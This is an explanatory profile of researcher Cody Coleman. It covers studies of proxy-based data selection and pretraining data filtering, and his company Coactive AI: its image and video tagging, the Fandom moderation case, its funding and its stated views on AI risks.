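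Training settings can also make a proxy model's results misleading. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with small models and then with larger ones, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. A slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training adjusts the model, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. The correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings was below 0.75 at usual learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. Their largest models had a billion parameters, so using very low learning rates is untested as a remedy for larger models, where choosing the wrong dataset costs the most money.

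Proxies are still used as Coleman first used them, to pick individual examples, in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks. In *SPICE* (2026), models of more than 70 billion parameters did at least as well when fine-tuned on data chosen by small proxies as when fine-tuned on all the data. But a Llama proxy chose poorly for a Qwen model, so Coleman's finding that very different designs can stand in for each other does not always hold. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that some small proxies beat a larger one, but a 160-million-parameter model did no better than chance on several tasks. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), larger proxies generally chose better, and a few chose better than the target model itself.

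*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a 2-billion-parameter proxy to select data for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. The team, which included Baharan Mirzasoleiman, who had also worked on Coleman's proxy paper, dropped half of a 665,000-example dataset without losing performance. But the whole process was only 1.2 times faster because training the proxy took so much compute. None of the earlier methods they tested consistently beat random selection. *ScalSelect* (2026) uses no proxy and, with 16 percent of the data, keeps over 97.5 percent of the performance achieved with the full dataset.

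Using a proxy can also increase the number of labels needed. In *Feature Alignment*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2024) studied active learning for pretrained models, using embeddings computed in advance. The proxy chose worse examples to label, and the extra labels sometimes cost more than the computing it saved. They reduced this loss by updating the embeddings during active learning.

### Quality over quantity

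In his 2022 talk, subtitled "Quality over Quantity", Coleman argued that large datasets are often redundant, so developers waste time, money and energy on examples that add little. He said careful selection could make machine learning "faster, cheaper, and better".

The strongest evidence against the last of those claims comes from another Stanford group. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, for which developers normally filter web text heavily. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five once they had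 trained for long enough.

Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about Paris still puts "Paris" near "France". The researchers reasoned that false statements would do more harm than shuffled text, but they found few false statements in the web pages they checked.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text once training used around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. The projection extrapolates far beyond their largest sample, which had 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important while computing is limited.

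Other studies disagree about how quickly the balance shifts. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of text to keep grew as computing increased, from 3 percent towards a predicted 10 or 30 percent, depending on the source. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating well-filtered text could work better than using a larger, less filtered set, provided the training settings were adjusted for the repetition.

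Coleman's argument is strongest where people have to label the data, because nobody can label 10 billion images to find the few that show a delivery truck. Web text needs no labels, so a developer with enough computing power can use all of it. In the talk, he still suggested that it "would be awesome" to reduce unlabelled text datasets to a core-set. For such text, the evidence supports "faster" and "cheaper" more strongly than "better". His own ImageNet results in 2019 followed the same pattern, as every smaller set of images made the final model less accurate.

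## What does Coactive AI do, and what has Coleman said about AI and its risks?

In 2021, the year he finished his doctorate, Coleman founded Coactive AI with William Gaviria Rojas, a friend from MIT. The company sells software built on the kind of image search and data selection Coleman had researched.

### How the company began

The two met in a summer programme before their first year at MIT. Gaviria Rojas earned a doctorate in materials science at Northwestern University, then became a data scientist at eBay. MIT traces the company to a car journey they made after he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020 and needed help transporting his couch. In Stanford eCorner's *Starting from ‘Why’* (2023), Coleman told students that Gaviria Rojas had asked what Coleman would do after his doctorate, and that he had answered with a rough idea for a company that did not yet have a name. Gaviria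 Rojas offered to join him, and spent his nights and weekends reading AI papers for six to nine months before they started.

The idea came out of Coleman's work at Pinterest and Facebook. According to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backed the company, he worked at Facebook on active learning for content moderation (finding and removing posts that break a site's rules). In the Stanford talk, Coleman said he had seen large internet companies use AI on their images and video to improve search, recommendations and advertising, which had taken them years and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Most other companies left such material in storage, because an ordinary database can find every order above $100 but treats a photograph as a block of bytes.

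Coleman's first sales pitch promised to "bring structure to unstructured data" and included a flow chart and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Customers did not respond, and he learned to start with their problems. By autumn 2023 the company had 16 or 17 full-time staff.

Coleman told the students he wanted to build a billion-dollar company, partly to prove that someone with his background could. The founders' first business goal was to beat the record of Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had backed them and had sold his own start-up for $1.26 billion.

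### From an image to a tag

A customer connects its library of images or video to Coactive's software, which samples frames from each video. Pretrained models then turn the pictures and sound into embeddings. Coactive stores these embeddings, so the customer can later use the library for something else without paying to process it again.

The customer then defines a concept, which may be an everyday one, such as "orange shirt", or one that matters only to that business, such as Coactive's example of a "salty moment" in a reality show. Sometimes the software can tag content from a written description alone, which engineers call zero-shot tagging. If the results are poor, people mark some examples as right or wrong, and the software trains a small extra layer on top of the pretrained model without changing the model itself.

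The software can now score every picture or scene for how well it fits the concept. A journalist can search by those scores, and a moderator can set a score above which the software removes an image. An analyst can use SQL to count the uploaded images of a certain kind and see who uploaded them.

Casado and Bornstein (2023) argued in *Investing in Coactive* that a pretrained model was not enough by itself, because it learns from pictures on the public internet, while a business may have unusual cameras, settings or categories. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it did well on cars and food but far worse on satellite images and tumours.

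In a press release for its autumn 2025 version, Coactive AI reports 81 percent accuracy for zero-shot tagging. The company's figures are hard to interpret because it does not name the test, and it describes the result as a 50 percent improvement in one place and as nearly double earlier results in another.

### Reuters and Fandom

Reuters supplies pictures to the world's journalists. Its reporters used to tag each photograph by hand, and Coleman told MIT that the work was so slow that people often skipped it. A search could then miss relevant pictures in the database. Sendbird's *Why multimodal data is the next enterprise AI advantage*, based on an interview with Coleman, gives the example of a search for "Kamala on SNL", which might have returned a single result. Journalists can now switch on an AI search based on what an image or video shows. Coleman says the results are vastly better,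 but he has given no measurements.

Fandom hosts fan-written encyclopedias about games, films and television. Users upload about 2.2 million images a month, and about 0.5 percent of them, or 11,000, break the rules. Some people deliberately post pornography on pages about *My Little Pony*.

Florent Blachot, Fandom's head of data, explained in MLOps Community's *Enhancing AI Quality for Content Understanding in Visual Data* (2024) why standard moderation tools had failed. They tended to misclassify pictures of aliens, such as *Star Trek*'s Klingons, as blood or violence. Fandom also needed different limits for different communities, because it accepts mild nudity on *Game of Thrones* pages but not on *My Little Pony* pages. Some of the worst uploads were screenshots of racist messages, which looked harmless to a model that could not process text.

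Speaking with Coleman, Gaviria Rojas said that a general model for images and text got the system "about 65% of the way there", and that further training on Fandom's categories raised this to 90%. The company found examples for that training with SEALS, Coleman's neighbour search. In Gaviria Rojas's example, SEALS cut the candidates in each round from 2.2 million images to about 1,000.

The finished system gives each image a score between 1 and 100 for each of 25 labels, such as "gore" or "nudity". Coactive AI (2024) describes the rules in a case study:

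| Score | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| 90 or above | The software rejects it |
| 10 to 90 | A person reviews it |
| Below 10 | It stays on the site |

The software now decides about 90 percent of cases without human review. According to the case study, human review time fell from 500 hours a week to at most 130, and costs fell by half. Hours fell less than the number of images needing review, presumably because people now review the harder images. Blachot said the system had not automatically approved any bad images, which was Fandom's most important requirement, but he did not explain how Fandom would detect one that got through.

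Coleman told MIT that review used to take 24 to 48 hours and now takes about 500 milliseconds on average. Sendbird puts the figures at two days and 250 milliseconds. In the case study, Blachot says more carefully that some images could stay up for 24 to 36 hours before removal, and that the new process takes less than half a second on average. The popular comparison therefore compares the slowest old cases with the typical new one. The tenth of images that people still review must take longer than half a second.

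The Fandom project is also weak evidence for the investors' claim that customers need to label only "a few example data points". Blachot said Fandom gave Coactive 20 million images that Fandom had already approved or rejected, about nine months of uploads. (The case study calls all 20 million "problematic", but at 11,000 violations a month Fandom would have needed 150 years to collect them.) The 25 categories were finer than approved or rejected, so there may still have been few examples of each. A customer without moderation records might find the work harder.

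### Who paid for it

Coactive AI announced its first funding on 21 March 2023, after about 18 months of working without publicity. The company said it had raised a total of $14 million in its seed and Series A rounds, the first two rounds a start-up usually raises. The main investors were Andreessen Horowitz, which took part in both rounds, and Bessemer Venture Partners, which co-led the Series A (Robinson, Teng Wade and Dadi, 2023, *Unleashing the full potential of unstructured visual content with Coactive AI*). Fei-Fei Li, who had sat on Coleman's dissertation committee, was one of the individual investors.

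Coactive raised a $30 million Series B round in May 2024, bringing the total from its three rounds to $44 million. Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective led the round with Cherryrock Capital, a new fund making its first investment. Three earlier backers, including Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer, invested again. Daily Research News' *Funds for Video Analysis Firm Coactive* reported a valuation of around $200 million, four times the previous one, according to UrbanGeekz (2024).

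The announcements included a lot of praise. Latham & Watkins (2024) called Coactive "the leading platform for analyzing images and videos", but the firm represented the company in the deal. The investors also gain if the company looks successful, so their announcements are much better evidence of the sums invested than of how well the software works.

### When anyone can buy embeddings

Companies can now turn their videos into embeddings without a research team. In April 2026, S&P Global (2026) listed several general models that do this, including Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which handles text, images, video, audio and documents. Coactive also uses models from other companies, and in a 2025 release it named OpenAI, Google and Alibaba among its suppliers. NAB Show's *One Pass, Infinite Intelligence* (2026) describes a session that presented Coactive's product as built on Amazon's Nova embeddings.

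Better general models therefore improve Coactive's product without any research on its part, but they also threaten its business, because a customer with good engineers can buy the same models directly. Coactive has to earn its fee from the rest of the system, which stores the embeddings, adapts the models to a customer's own categories and lets staff who can't program use the results.

Coleman argues that customers will keep needing this. He told Sendbird that "no single model will 'just work'" for all the content and unusual cases a large company has, and compared Coactive to Windows or macOS, which made computer chips usable. Coactive can replace one model with another as models improve. In MindMakers' *How the Founder of Coactive AI Is Bridging the Gap*, he said this lets customers "ride that wave of progress" without depending on one approach. Some competitors are instead betting on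 a single model. In NAB Show's *The Multimodal Frontier*, Reka advertises one that takes in video, images and text together.

Public evidence does not settle who is right. Coleman said in the 2025 release that his platform worked "faster and more effectively than relying on foundation models alone", meaning large pretrained models used without his company's software, but the release contains no comparison to support this. Coactive has since published *MediaPerf*, a benchmark developed with Nvidia that tests how accurately, quickly and cheaply 17 general models tag and summarise 2,003 video advertisements. The benchmark does not include Coactive's own platform, so it does not provide that comparison either, and it does not yet cover search with embeddings. No video is longer than two and a half minutes, so the results may not apply to films or sports broadcasts.

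The company has also moved towards advertising. Advertisers usually target viewers using data about them, which privacy rules are making scarcer. Coactive offers to match advertisements to what is on the screen instead. In an interview for NAB Show (2026), a broadcasting trade fair, Gaviria Rojas called this a major growth opportunity. In April 2026, the company's home page listed advertising first among the uses for its software, ahead of moderation. The company claims that a large streaming service used Coactive to assemble a package of advertising slots around sustainability in minutes, after checking 9 million minutes of video. Live Nation, the concert company, is using the software to find sponsors' logos and other material in its recordings.

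*Fast Company*'s annual list, *The most innovative companies in applied AI for 2026* (Sullivan and Dey, 2026), included Coactive. Coleman was still chief executive in late 2026, according to the AI conference HumanX.

### Helping people or replacing them

"Coactive" means working together, and Coleman has repeatedly said the company's purpose is to help people and machines do that. In his 2023 Stanford talk, he said the aim was for machines to "accelerate, augment" and accommodate people, not "to replace human beings". He told MIT in June 2025 that the idea mattered more than ever because "AI can either pull us apart or bring us together", but did not explain how it might pull people apart. He said he wanted Coactive to help bring people together.

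In the same interview, he said people had always had to bend over a keyboard and mouse to give computers information in a usable form, but now they can talk to a computer or show it a picture. He expects this to blur the line between the digital and physical worlds, and he presented the change as a good thing.

Fandom's experience shows that helping people can be hard to separate from replacing them. Its moderators see far fewer disturbing pictures, and Blachot called the benefit to their mental health "priceless". But Fandom had hired contractors for some of that work, and the software cut the hours by about three-quarters. The case study does not report what happened to the contractors. Coleman has not said how he would distinguish a job that AI has improved from one it has mostly eliminated.

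His other stated aim is wider access to AI. In August 2024 he repeated to UrbanGeekz his complaint about how much expertise and equipment AI had required. Coactive serves this aim in a limited way. Staff without machine learning training can use its software, but the company builds it for medium-sized and large businesses rather than individuals.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Coleman's clearest connection to concern about extreme risks from AI is the Open Phil AI Fellowship he won in 2020, before Coactive AI existed. The fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants and expected to spend about $2.3 million on them over five years.

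The organisation thought AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. It expected the change to be good on balance but saw significant risks. It chose fellows for their academic ability, careful reasoning and interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects "a central focus of their research". The fellows could decide for themselves which research would help most.

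Some of the ten were working directly on AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, for example, was designing tests of how well a model's behaviour matched human values. Coleman's entry describes his work on lowering the cost of machine learning, including DAWNBench, MLPerf and data selection, and does not mention risk. In the 2023 talk he summed up the fellowship as "trying to mitigate the catastrophic risks of AI", which describes the funder's purpose better than his own research at the time. He used the phrase while quickly listing his past positions and did not say which catastrophes he meant or how likely he thought they were.

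### The risks he has named

Later in the same talk, short of time, Coleman listed several problems with the data behind AI. He said that data labelers and content moderators in developing countries were being exploited. He mentioned ethical questions about intellectual property and AI art, since image generators learn from artists' work. He also warned that material which should never have been online was influencing models and might make them behave harmfully. He said large datasets can also misrepresent groups of people because their content is so unevenly distributed.

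These harms were all already happening or could follow directly from bad data, and they are close to his own field. He named each in a sentence or less and proposed no remedy. He did not say, for instance, whether artists should be paid for training data or what labelling companies owe their workers. He also warned businesses that badly managed content could endanger online communities, violate users' privacy and make customers lose trust in a brand. Coactive sells moderation software to solve this problem.

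His later interviews are mostly about business. He told MindMakers that the pace of progress in AI was "only going to accelerate", and that customers should therefore avoid being tied to one model. In that interview's published notes, the MIT and Sendbird articles, and the 2025 press release, he takes no position on how governments should regulate AI, whether developers should slow down, or how to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). His 2026 HumanX session was about making unstructured data useful for AI.
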